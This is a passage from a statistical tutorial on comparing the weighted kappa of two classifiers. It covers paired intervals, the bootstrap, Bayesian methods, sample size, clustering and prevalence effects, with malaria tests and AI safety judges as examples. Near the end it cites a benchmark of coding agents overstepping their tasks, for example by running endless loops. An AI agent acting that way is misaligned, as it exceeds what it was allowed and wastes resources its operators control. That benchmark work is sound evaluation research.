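Each test's φ should average zero across the 300 people, which is a useful check on the arithmetic. The differences then also average zero, so their standard deviation is the square root of their mean square. Squaring each difference, multiplying by the number of people who have it and adding up the results gives 351.0. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives 1.082, so the standard error is 1.082/√300 = 0.0625.

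The difference between the kappas is −0.223, which gives z = −3.57 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.0004. The 95% interval runs from −0.345 to −0.100, matching the one Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad published. The rapid test therefore has the higher kappa at this weight, by between 0.10 and 0.35.

Most of the uncertainty comes from a small part of the sample. The 40 infections that only the rapid test caught and the 24 false positives that only it produced account for 84% of the total of 351. The 181 people whom both tests correctly cleared add almost nothing. Items on which the classifiers agree can still affect the uncertainty, whereas McNemar's test compares accuracy using only the disagreements. The 41 infections that both tests caught contribute 14% of the total, because each one raises microscopy's kappa more than the rapid test's.

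If we ignored the pairing and combined the two tests' standard errors (0.0556 for microscopy and 0.0419 for the rapid test) as if they came from different people, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0696 instead of 0.0625. The correlation between the two kappas is only about 0.20, so the pairing helps modestly, narrowing the interval as much as testing about 24% more people would. *Testing the equality of two dependent kappa statistics* (Donner et al., 2000) examined two raters who judge the same subjects in two settings, and found that adjusting for the dependence tends to be worthwhile only if the correlation between settings is about as strong as the correlations within them. With the item-by-item method, however, the adjustment takes no extra work.

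### How the verdict changes with the weight

Near the crossover at c′ = 0.19, the data can't separate the two tests. Repeating the calculation at other weights gives the following results.

| c | Microscopy | Rapid test | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.625 | 0.193 | 0.060 to 0.326 |
| 0.1 | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.084 | −0.041 to 0.208 |
| 0.2 | 0.653 | 0.661 | −0.008 | −0.133 to 0.116 |
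| 0.3 | 0.593 | 0.681 | −0.088 | −0.213 to 0.037 |
| 0.4 | 0.543 | 0.701 | −0.159 | −0.283 to −0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.723 | −0.223 | −0.345 to −0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.433 | 0.772 | −0.339 | −0.455 to −0.223 |
| 0.9 | 0.382 | 0.827 | −0.445 | −0.557 to −0.333 |

The interval contains zero when c is between about 0.06 and 0.35. Above that range, the rapid test is clearly better. The result becomes unclear only if a false positive is considered nearly twice as bad as a miss, and microscopy is clearly better only if a false positive is considered about 16 times as bad. That last result is shaky because it depends on microscopy's six false positives.

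An interval that contains zero doesn't mean that the tests are equally good. At c = 0.2 the estimated difference is close to zero, but the interval still allows a lead of more than 0.1 for either test. An evaluator should also choose c before seeing the results, because trying many values and reporting the one with the clearest difference will produce spurious differences more than 5% of the time.

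For Judge A and Judge B, the same method gives a range of standard errors for the difference in kappa across the 1,470 possible tables. The standard error is smallest when the overlap is as large as the published counts allow, and largest when the overlap is as small as they allow.

| How bad is a miss? | Judge A minus Judge B | 95% interval, largest overlap | 95% interval, smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
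| As bad as a false alarm | −0.037 | −0.103 to 0.030 | −0.160 to 0.087 |
| 5 times as bad | 0.072 | −0.009 to 0.154 | −0.087 to 0.231 |
| False alarms have no weight | 0.191 | 0.095 to 0.287 | −0.006 to 0.388 |

B's lead in Cohen's kappa is therefore unclear whatever the overlap, and so is A's lead when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. If only misses matter, A is clearly ahead with the largest possible overlap, but the interval just includes zero with the smallest.

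For these judges, the effect of pairing on the standard error depends on how much their mistakes overlap. At c = 0.5, treating the two kappas as independent gives a standard error of 0.060. The correct value is 0.034 when the mistakes overlap as much as possible and 0.063 when they overlap as little as possible.

### Intervals for the ratio

A difference of 0.05 means more between kappas of 0.05 and 0.10 than between kappas of 0.80 and 0.85, and a ratio expresses this better. *Asymptotic Confidence Intervals for the Difference and the Ratio*, by Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad, studies three intervals for the difference and five for the ratio. The true kappas are equal if their ratio is 1, so the evaluator checks whether the interval for the ratio contains 1, rather than 0 as for the difference.

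At c = 0.5, microscopy's kappa is 0.692 times the rapid test's. The Wald interval for this ratio, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 0.537 to 0.847. A drawback of this method is that the result depends on which kappa is the numerator. Dividing the rapid test's kappa by microscopy's gives an interval of 1.121 to 1.769, but taking reciprocals of the first interval's limits gives 1.181 to 1.862.

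Calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale solves this problem. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is the standard deviation of φ₁/κ₁ − φ₂/κ₂ divided by √n, or 0.114 here. Dividing and multiplying 0.692 by e^(1.96 × 0.114) gives an interval of 0.553 to 0.866. Swapping the tests gives the reciprocals of these limits.

Fieller's method avoids calculating a standard error for the ratio at all. If the true ratio is θ, then κ₁ − θκ₂ should be zero apart from sampling error. The method keeps every value of θ for which this quantity is within 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero. The limits are the two solutions of

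(κ₁ − θκ₂)² = 1.96² × [Var(κ₁) − 2θCov(κ₁, κ₂) + θ²Var(κ₂)]

For the malaria tests, the variances are 0.00309 for microscopy and 0.00176 for the rapid test, and the covariance is 0.00047. The solutions are 0.541 and 0.854. At θ = 1 the calculation is the same as Bloch's test, so a Fieller interval contains 1 exactly when the Wald interval for the difference contains 0. The Wald and logarithmic intervals for the ratio can contradict the test when the result is close to the significance threshold.

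Fieller's method doesn't give a finite interval for the ratio of the two kappas if the kappa in the denominator isn't clearly different from zero. The ratio could then be arbitrarily large, so the method gives an unbounded range. That range correctly reflects the uncertainty, but an evaluator would do better to report the difference between the kappas.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula for the standard error with repeated sampling from the data. For the malaria tests, a computer draws 300 people at random from the original 300, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the difference between the two kappas in this sample, then repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

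Each draw must keep a person's PCR result and both test results together. Resampling each test's results separately would break the pairs and give a standard error close to the 0.0696 we found by ignoring the pairing.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed this method for two correlated kappas in 1996. Vanbelle and Albert (2008), in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, extended it to three or more kappas and noted that it also works for weighted kappa. In one example, they compared two depression questionnaires with a medical diagnosis in 50 patients. The kappas were 0.54 and 0.75, about as far apart as those of the malaria tests, but with so few patients the p-value was 0.14. The choice of method made little difference, since two other methods gave a p-value of 0.13. In Vanbelle and Albert's simulations with 50 to 100 subjects, the bootstrap test gave false positives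 slightly too often. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100.

With more than two classifiers, comparing every pair separately increases the chance of finding a spurious difference. Vanbelle and Albert's method begins with a single test of whether all the kappas are equal. *Comparison of weighted kappa coefficients of multiple binary diagnostic tests* provides a large-sample test of the same kind for weighted kappas measured against one gold standard.

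The bootstrap also adapts easily to more complicated designs. Safety test sets often contain groups of similar items, such as rewordings of one harmful request, and a classifier that misses one may well miss the rest. Treating such items as independent makes the interval too narrow. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) provides a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole groups instead of single items, and a method based on simple matrix calculations. The equivalent in the hand calculation is to add up φ₁ − φ₂ within each group, square the totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n.

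Cut-offs can cause a similar problem. If an evaluator chose each classifier's cut-off to get the best results on the test set, the ordinary standard error doesn't account for that choice. Bloch proposed the bootstrap for tests whose cut-offs were chosen by scanning the data. The program should then choose the cut-offs again in every bootstrap sample, as the evaluator did in the original sample.

### Bayesian intervals with and without the pairs

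A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the observed counts. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad use separate distributions for each test's sensitivity and specificity. With a flat prior, for example, microscopy's 41 hits and 48 misses give its sensitivity a beta distribution with parameters 42 and 49, and the rapid test's 81 hits and 8 misses give parameters 82 and 9. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the two kappas and their difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

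The method is flawed because the computer draws the two sensitivities separately. In the actual data, the rapid test caught every infection that microscopy caught, but the calculation doesn't use this overlap. Any data with the same totals for each test would give the same interval, however much the detected infections overlapped. The method therefore loses the precision gained by pairing, and its interval for the malaria tests is more than a tenth too wide.

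Putting one prior on all eight cells, one for each combination of gold label and the two classifiers' verdicts, preserves the pairing. The natural choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the beta distribution to more than two categories. *Don't Pass@k* uses it for the possible outcomes of a single model on each item. The evaluator adds a small prior count to each cell's observed count, and the computer repeatedly draws eight shares that add up to 1 from the resulting distribution. Each draw determines the prevalence and both kappas, so the difference between the kappas reflects the overlap in verdicts. The proportion of draws in which the first classifier has the higher kappa estimates the probability that it is better at the chosen weight, given the data and the prior.

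The Dirichlet prior also handles empty cells better than the bootstrap does. No patient had an infection that microscopy caught and the rapid test missed, so no bootstrap sample can contain one, although such patients surely exist. The prior count gives this cell a small positive probability. Empty cells are likely in safety test sets too, because the few harmful items are divided among four cells.

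The size of the prior count matters when data are scarce. Adding one person to each cell of the malaria table changes the difference at c = 0.5 from −0.223 to −0.216, while adding an eighth of a person to each cell changes it only to −0.222. The larger count adds four infected people, which is few compared with the 89 already in the table but would be many in a test set with only ten harmful items.

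## How many labelled items does a trustworthy comparison need?

The intervals above are approximations that improve as the sample grows. A test set must be large enough that a 95% interval contains the true difference about 95% of the time and is narrow enough to separate the classifiers. The number of harmful items usually matters more than the total for both requirements. For example, the judges' 1,000 items included 83 harmful ones, which were too few to show which judge has the higher Cohen's kappa.

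### How the intervals perform in simulations

Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad checked their intervals by simulation in *Asymptotic Confidence Intervals for the Difference and the Ratio*. They fixed the true kappas of two tests and generated 10,000 samples for each setting. They then counted how often each 95% interval contained the true value (its coverage) and treated coverage of 93% or less as a failure. Sample sizes ran from 25 to 1,000 and prevalence from 5% to 50%.

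The table gives their results for a setting with 5% prevalence, where the true kappas at c = 0.9 are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Items | Harmful items, on average | Wald, difference | Average width | Bootstrap, difference | Wald, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.823 | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.934 | 0.642 | 0.763 | 0.971 |
| 300 | 15 | 0.922 | 0.533 | 0.745 | 0.946 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.933 | 0.404 | 0.799 | 0.943 |
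| 1,000 | 50 | 0.948 | 0.282 | 0.913 | 0.947 |

With 500 items, the bootstrap interval for the difference misses the true value one time in five, while the Wald interval contains it close to the nominal 95% of the time. Their average widths are almost the same (0.393 for the bootstrap and 0.404 for Wald), so width alone doesn't explain the bootstrap's poor coverage. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad used a bias-corrected bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles used as limits, so the plain version described earlier may perform differently.

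An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. At 500 items the Wald interval is 0.40 wide, twice the true difference of 0.2. Judging by the interval widths, a study would detect that difference only about half the time with 500 items and about 80% of the time with 1,000.

Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad derive three rules from their simulations:

- Below 100 items, add 0.5 to each of the eight cells and use the Wald interval for the ratio.
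- From 100 to 400 items, use the Wald interval for the ratio without adding anything.
- From 500 items, use any of the intervals for the difference or the ratio.

The last rule is too lenient when prevalence is low. By their own criterion, the bootstrap interval for the difference fails at 5% prevalence with 500 or 1,000 items, and in one setting with 10% prevalence and 500 items, where its coverage is 0.892. The logarithmic interval for the ratio narrowly fails at 5% prevalence with 500 items, where its coverage is 0.925. A Wald interval is safer at these prevalences.

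The first rule keeps coverage high by producing very wide intervals. In one setting with 25 items and a true ratio of 0.25, the adjusted interval contained the true ratio 99.9% of the time, but its average width was 1.8, so it could rarely show which test is better.

Some of the results for small samples are also hard to explain. With 25 items, half of them positive, and a true difference of −0.6, the Wald interval had an average width of 0.87 but contained the true difference only 33.5% of the time. An interval that wide should miss far less often if the estimates centre on the true value. The simulations kept only samples in which every kappa and variance could be estimated, which may have distorted the results. This selection matters most when positives are scarce, because at 5% prevalence more than a quarter of samples of 25 contain none.

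No setting had a prevalence below 5%, so these rules don't cover a chat service where one message in 200 is harmful, even if it labels thousands of messages. Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal-approximation intervals with fewer than a few hundred items, but a few hundred messages from such a service would include only one or two harmful ones.

Strong overlap between the classifiers' verdicts can also make real differences harder to detect at low prevalence. Roldán-Nofuentes and Olvera-Porcel simulated tests of the average kappa for two equally good classifiers, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. With 5% prevalence and 500 items, it did so 5.4% of the time when the classifiers erred independently, but only 1.1% when their verdicts overlapped strongly. With 2,000 items and strong overlap, the rate was still only 4.2%. A test that finds false differences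 less often than it should will also miss more real ones. In the strong-overlap setting, 500 items contain about 25 harmful ones, and the two classifiers disagree on only about two of those.

### Why the number of harmful items limits precision

The variances of sensitivity and specificity are

Var(Se) = Se(1 − Se)/(np) and Var(Sp) = Sp(1 − Sp)/(nq)

where np is the number of harmful items and nq the number of harmless ones. For Judge A, the 83 harmful items determine sensitivity to within about 9 percentage points either way, while the 917 harmless items determine specificity to within about 2.

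The same imbalance affects the difference in kappa. If we apply the per-item formula to the two judges at c = 0.5 and assume that they err independently, harmful items contribute 68% of the sum of squares used to compute the standard error, although they are only 8.3% of the sample. On average, a harmful item contributes about 23 times as much as a harmless one.

A test set with lower prevalence therefore needs many more labels for similar precision. To find 83 harmful items, an evaluator who samples at random must label about 1,660 items at 5% prevalence, 8,300 at 1% and 83,000 at 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 items at 1% prevalence would contain only about ten harmful ones, and Judge A's sensitivity would be uncertain by about 26 percentage points either way. The evaluator can reduce the labelling work by deliberately adding harmful items, but must then correct for this when calculating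 kappa.

### What would separate the two judges

At c = 0.5, Judge B's lead of 0.037 is unclear however much the judges' verdicts overlap, but the overlap affects how many items we would need to determine whether B is better. We can reasonably assume that the judges err independently given the gold label, meaning that A missing a harmful item doesn't change the probability that B misses it, and likewise for false alarms on harmless items. The table compares this case with the largest overlap that the published counts allow.

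| | Independent errors | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 95% interval | −0.143 to 0.070 | −0.103 to 0.030 |
| Items needed to detect a difference of 0.037 | about 17,300 | about 6,700 |
| Items needed to detect a difference of 0.10 | about 2,300 | about 900 |

The last two rows come from a power analysis, which finds the sample size that gives a chosen probability of detecting a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% level, the formula is

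n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of (φ_A − φ_B) / difference²

The variance is 2.95 with independent errors and 1.14 with the largest overlap. With independent errors, a sample of 17,300 items would contain about 1,400 harmful ones, 17 times as many as Collot and colleagues had.

The observed difference of 0.037 is too uncertain to be a good target for planning. A better target is the smallest difference that would change the decision, chosen before collecting labels. If a gap of less than 0.10 wouldn't justify switching classifiers, one to two thousand test items may be enough, depending on the overlap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments for outside evaluators, also recommends power analysis for judging whether a test has enough items. It mainly covers tests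 of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards.

These calculations concern the wider population from which the test items came. On the 1,000 test items themselves, Judge B does have the higher kappa. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier for future traffic needs the estimate for the larger population.

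### Choosing the sample size from a pilot

A power analysis requires the variance of the difference, which depends on sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and overlap. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad estimate these from a pilot sample and aim for a chosen precision in the ratio of the two kappas, with the smaller kappa on top. Precision here means half the width of the 95% Wald interval. The steps are:

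1. Label a pilot sample, generally of at least 100 items, run both classifiers on it, and calculate the interval for the ratio.
2. Stop if the interval is narrow enough. Otherwise, use the pilot estimates to calculate the total number of items needed.
3. Label the additional items, recalculate the interval from the full sample, and repeat the process if it is still too wide.

Their formula for step 2 is long, but it has a simple equivalent. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so

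new sample size = pilot size × (current half-width / desired half-width)²

In the malaria study at c = 0.9, microscopy's kappa was 0.462 times the rapid test's, with an interval from 0.341 to 0.582, a half-width of 0.1205. To reduce the half-width to 0.10, the study would need 300 × (0.1205/0.10)², or about 435 people, 135 more than the original 300.

For the two judges at c = 0.5, the ratio is 0.91. Estimating it with a half-width of 0.10 would require about 2,200 items with the largest overlap and about 5,900 with independent errors. If the ratio stayed at 0.91, the interval would run from 0.81 to 1.01, which includes 1, so it wouldn't show which judge is better. The half-width should therefore be smaller than the distance between 1 and the ratio that would matter in practice.

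Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad conclude that the choice of pilot hardly affects the calculated sample size. In their simulations, the average calculated size was within 2.4% of the correct one. But each simulated pilot was as large as the final sample, between 736 and 5,104 items, so the results don't show how well a pilot of 100 would work. At 5% prevalence, a pilot of 100 would contain about five harmful items, and its estimates of sensitivity and overlap would be very rough. It would be sensible to recalculate the sample size after each batch of labels.

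An evaluator can reasonably stop adding items when the interval reaches a planned width, but one who keeps adding them until the interval excludes zero will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

### Near-duplicates and conversations

All the sample sizes so far assume independent items. Rewordings of one request, or several turns from one conversation, usually contain less information than the same number of independent items.

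Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error of a language model's test score changes when it accounts for groups of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems that each appeared in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test. The correction depends on how similar the results are within each group, so an evaluator has to calculate it from the data.

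To compare two models, Miller sums their score differences within each group before squaring, as the kappa calculation does with φ_A − φ_B.

Suppose the judges' test set contains two rewordings of a harmful request, and Judge A catches both while Judge B misses both. At c = 0.5, each rewording has a difference of 6.72. As separate items they add 2 × 6.72², or 90, to the squared total. As one group they add (6.72 + 6.72)², or 181. If each judge caught only the rewording that the other missed, the two differences would nearly cancel, and the group would add about 1. A judge tends to give rewordings the same verdict, so grouping usually widens the interval.

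A rule from survey sampling helps with planning. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. In our case, ρ is the correlation between the values of φ_A − φ_B in a group. With five rewordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 1,000 items are worth about 333 independent ones. With independent errors between the judges, their interval would widen from −0.143 to 0.070 to −0.221 to 0.148.

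The grouped standard error is unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level find false differences 8% to 12% of the time. If the 83 harmful items were rewordings of 17 requests, the comparison would probably have this problem even with hundreds of groups of harmless items, because most of the uncertainty comes from the harmful ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals can also fail on grouped questions.

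Which items belong in the same group depends on how the evaluator collected them. If they sampled whole conversations, each conversation is a group, even if its turns cover different topics. If they sampled individual messages at random from a large service, two messages on the same topic don't need to be grouped. If one person or model wrote many variations of a request, all the variations of that request form a group.

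In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) compared four safety classifiers that check a computer-using agent's next action, using 324 human-labelled actions. They used a model to screen out proposed actions that were too similar to earlier ones, which reduces duplication. But they sometimes took several actions from the same agent run, and their bootstrap resampled actions individually, as if they were independent. The intervals may therefore be somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole runs, or whole tasks when several runs share one, would fix this.

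Repeated verdicts on the same item should also form one group. A classifier that reasons before it answers may flag a prompt on one run and pass it on the next. Running it five times on 83 harmful items gives a better estimate of its average behaviour on those items, but doesn't produce 415 independent harmful items. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

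### Cut-offs chosen on the test set

An evaluator who tries many cut-offs on the test set and keeps the one with the highest weighted kappa will tend to overestimate kappa, because that cut-off scored highest partly by chance.

Picking the cut-off with the highest estimated kappa can inflate that estimate by as much as the gap between two classifiers. Suppose ten cut-offs have the same true kappa, and each estimate has Judge A's standard error of 0.038. If the estimates were independent, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.06 on average. Neighbouring cut-offs give mostly the same verdicts, so the excess would be smaller. But the judges differ by only 0.037, so tuning just one of them could change their order.

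Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad suggest applying their intervals at each cut-off once the evaluator has set c, but they do not account for choosing a cut-off on the same data. Repeating the choice within every bootstrap sample, as described earlier, accounts for the extra variation. It is simpler to choose the cut-offs on separate labelled items and keep the test set for the comparison, but harmful items are scarce. Splitting the judges' test set in half would leave about 41 harmful items for the comparison and widen the interval by about 40%.

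### Comparing many classifiers

Comparing every pair of classifiers takes 3 tests for three classifiers, 10 for five and 36 for nine. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of finding a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 40%. Pairwise tests share classifiers and items, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

Holm's method controls this risk. With 36 comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit and treats that comparison and all the remaining ones as inconclusive. The malaria tests' difference at c = 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.0004, which is below the strictest limit of 0.0014, so it would still be significant as one of 36 comparisons.

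Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, to compare nine models' published accuracies on a test of 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points. The item-by-item results were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores as unpaired. A paired analysis would probably have found more of the gaps significant. Still, safety test sets are usually much smaller than this one, and few of their items may be harmful.

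The library can also resample whole groups of items. It works with average item scores, so to use it for kappa, an evaluator can add a classifier's kappa to each of that classifier's φ values. The average of the resulting item scores is that kappa, and the library can analyse them like any other scores.

The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the write-up. Each separate result for a language, type of harm or value of c counts as another comparison. Choosing one value of c and one main comparison in advance keeps the number small, and takes much less work than labelling thousands more items.

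## Why does the result change with the share of harmful content?

Weighted kappa depends on the share of harmful items, even when a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Judge B has the higher Cohen's kappa on the test set of Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of items are harmful. If half the items were harmful and both judges kept their sensitivity and specificity, Judge A would have the higher kappa. A kappa therefore describes a classifier's performance on a particular population, and the test population often differs from the one where the classifier will be used.

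### How prevalence enters the formula

The flag rate is Q = (1 − Sp) + pJ. Putting this into the formulas for κ(0) and κ(1) and turning them upside down gives

1/κ(0) = 1 + (1 − Sp)/(pJ)

1/κ(1) = 1 + (1 − Se)/(qJ)

As prevalence p rises, the fraction in the first line shrinks, so κ(0) rises. The harmless share q falls, so the fraction in the second line grows and κ(1) falls. Precision is poor when few items are harmful, because false alarms outnumber the hits. When few items are harmless, misses make up much of what the classifier passes.

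Because 1/κ(c) is a weighted average of these two reciprocals,

1/κ(c) = 1 + [(1 − c)(1 − Sp)/p + c(1 − Se)/q] / J

The false-alarm term is very large when p is near 0, and the miss term is very large when q is near 0. For any weight strictly between 0 and 1, kappa therefore starts near zero, rises to a peak and falls back towards zero, provided the classifier makes both kinds of error. Judge A's values follow this pattern:

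| Harmful share | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.833 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.190 | 0.716 |
| 8.3% | 0.260 | 0.379 | 0.546 | 0.700 |
| 25% | 0.514 | 0.577 | 0.628 | 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.577 | 0.560 |
| 90% | 0.792 | 0.323 | 0.232 | 0.203 |

The peak comes where

p/q = √[(1 − c)(1 − Sp) / (c(1 − Se))]

For Judge A, this prevalence is 44% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 26% when a miss is as bad as five false alarms.

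For fixed sensitivity, specificity and c, weighted kappa increases with prevalence over the whole range only when c is 0. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad state the increase without this condition, but their own example contradicts them. For a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, weighted kappa at c = 0.5 is 0.553 at 5% prevalence, 0.763 at 25%, 0.750 at 50% and 0.634 at 75%. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* correctly states that kappa can be low when a condition is either very rare or quite common.

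When harmful content is rarer, kappa falls only because of false alarms. Collot and colleagues report results for a second pair of judges, which check whether responses follow a required format, on 1,000 items, 20% of them positive. One judge catches 25% of the positive items and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest. The other catches 20% and has no false alarms. Their Cohen's kappas are 0.298 and 0.286. With the same rates at 1% prevalence, the first judge's kappa would fall to 0.121 and the second's would rise to 0.331. However, zero false alarms among 800 items doesn't prove that the second judge's true rate is zero, and a rate of 0.4% would lower its kappa at 1% prevalence to about 0.25.

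### Recalculating the comparison for another population

An evaluator who knows the prevalence in the target population can put it into the formula with the sensitivity and specificity from the test set. The table does this for Judge A and Judge B at c = 0.5. The last column shows how many false alarms one miss must outweigh for A to have the higher weighted kappa.

| Harmful share | Judge A | Judge B | A leads if a miss outweighs |
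|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.013 | 169 false alarms |
| 1% | 0.077 | 0.110 | 16.7 |
| 5% | 0.280 | 0.334 | 3.2 |
| 8.3% | 0.379 | 0.416 | 1.87 |
| 14.5% | 0.489 | 0.489 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.577 | 0.528 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0.17 |

The last column follows a simple rule. Setting the two kappas equal and rearranging shows that A leads whenever

(p/q) × (L/L′) > 0.169

The figure 0.169 depends only on the judges' sensitivities and specificities. Making harmful items ten times as common relative to harmless ones has the same effect on the ranking as making each miss ten times as bad.

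These recalculated values are still estimates from 83 harmful and 917 harmless items. If the judges err independently and the target prevalence is known exactly, the 95% interval for A's kappa minus B's is −0.070 to 0.005 at 1% prevalence and −0.021 to 0.267 at 50%. Both intervals contain zero, so the reversal at 14.5% is only the best estimate from this test set.

Published test sets fall on both sides of that point. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses two collections of prompts and responses with verdicts from both a language model and human annotators. If the model and the humans called similar shares unsafe, the agreement figures suggest that about half the items in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 18% of those in WildGuardMix are unsafe. Judge A would be ahead at either prevalence, although Judge B is ahead on Collot and colleagues' own set. In a product where one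 message in 200 is harmful, B would be ahead unless a miss were at least 34 times as bad as a false alarm.

Prevalence can also change while a classifier is in use. Sandoval and Topcu simulated attacks on a deployed classifier by adding material from one category of harm to recorded traffic, steadily raising the added material's share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. Some of this material was harmless, so prevalence rose by less than that, but a change on this scale could still move a service past the prevalence at which the ranking of the two classifiers reverses.

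It is tempting to estimate prevalence in live traffic from the classifier's own flag rate, which requires no labels. Rearranging the formula for Q gives

p = [Q − (1 − Sp)] / J

Estimating the share of harmful content from the flag rate works badly when harm is rare. Judge A would flag 14.5% of traffic with no harmful items and 15.1% of traffic in which 1% of items were harmful. The test set measures Judge A's specificity only to within about 2.3 percentage points, which makes the estimated share of harmful content uncertain by 3.7 points. The flag rate therefore can't distinguish 1% from zero, and the evaluator has to label a random sample of the traffic.

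### High agreement and low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. In the better-known one, kappa is low even though two raters agree on nearly everything, because almost all the items belong to one category. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are harmful and a classifier flags 20 harmless items instead. It agrees with the gold labels on 96% of items, but random flagging at the same rate would agree on 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. This low kappa is reasonable despite the 96% agreement, because the classifier found none of the harmful items.

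The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they use a category. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, and two classifiers each label 900 items correctly. The first makes 50 misses and 50 false alarms, so it flags exactly as many items as are harmful, and its kappa is 0.444. The second makes no misses and 100 false alarms, so it flags 200 items, and its kappa is 0.615. This may seem odd for two human raters, but it is easier to accept when one "rater" is the gold label, because the second classifier caught every harmful item.

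Sandoval and Topcu compared GPT-5-Nano's verdicts with human labels. The model agreed with the humans on 93.0% of items in WildGuardMix and 91.9% in PKU-SafeRLHF, but its kappa was lower on WildGuardMix (0.766) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.838). This is because the agreement expected by chance works out to about 70% for WildGuardMix and 50% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Chance would therefore produce disagreements on about 30% of items in WildGuardMix and 50% in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model avoided 77% and 84% of them, respectively.

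A difference in the share of unsafe items could alone produce a gap this large. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.919 would have a kappa of 0.838 when half the items are unsafe and 0.753 when 18% are. Without separate counts of misses and false alarms, we can't tell whether GPT-5-Nano was really worse on WildGuardMix.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their tasks, provides a more extreme case. It compared three language-model judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 agent runs. One violation was resource exhaustion, such as running endless loops or repeating a failing command. All three judges had kappas near zero on it, though their raw agreement ranged from 48.0% to 98.0%.

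Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero and negative kappas largely to the prevalence paradox. When violations are rare, they say, kappa falls mechanically even though agreement is high. If violations are the rare class, as the paper says, only one set of counts fits all three judges' published percentages and kappas for resource exhaustion, and in it the humans found three violations in the 200 runs.

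| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Violations found, of 3 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 | 103 |

The kappas are low because no judge separated the violations from the other runs. Claude flagged only one run, which was not a violation. DeepSeek flagged more than half of the runs, so high agreement does not explain its low kappa. Three violations are too few to rank the judges, but the 93.5% agreement is not evidence that Gemini, which Do and colleagues chose as their main judge, can detect this violation.

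Another of their measures shows that kappa can be high even when the labels are skewed. The judges decided whether an agent had read the files it needed and no others. Gemini agreed with the humans on 96.5% of runs, with a kappa of 0.85, while Claude agreed on 85.0%, with a kappa of only 0.08. Both were compared with the same human labels, about 13% of which were in the smaller class. A judge that gave every run the more common label would have agreed with the humans on about 87% of runs, slightly more than Claude did.

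According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox can arise because one outcome is very common among the items or because a rater assigns one outcome too often. Claude's result looks like the second case. Adding examples of the rare class will help in the first case, but the second requires a different prompt, cut-off or judge.

### Dropping kappa because of skew, or choosing it

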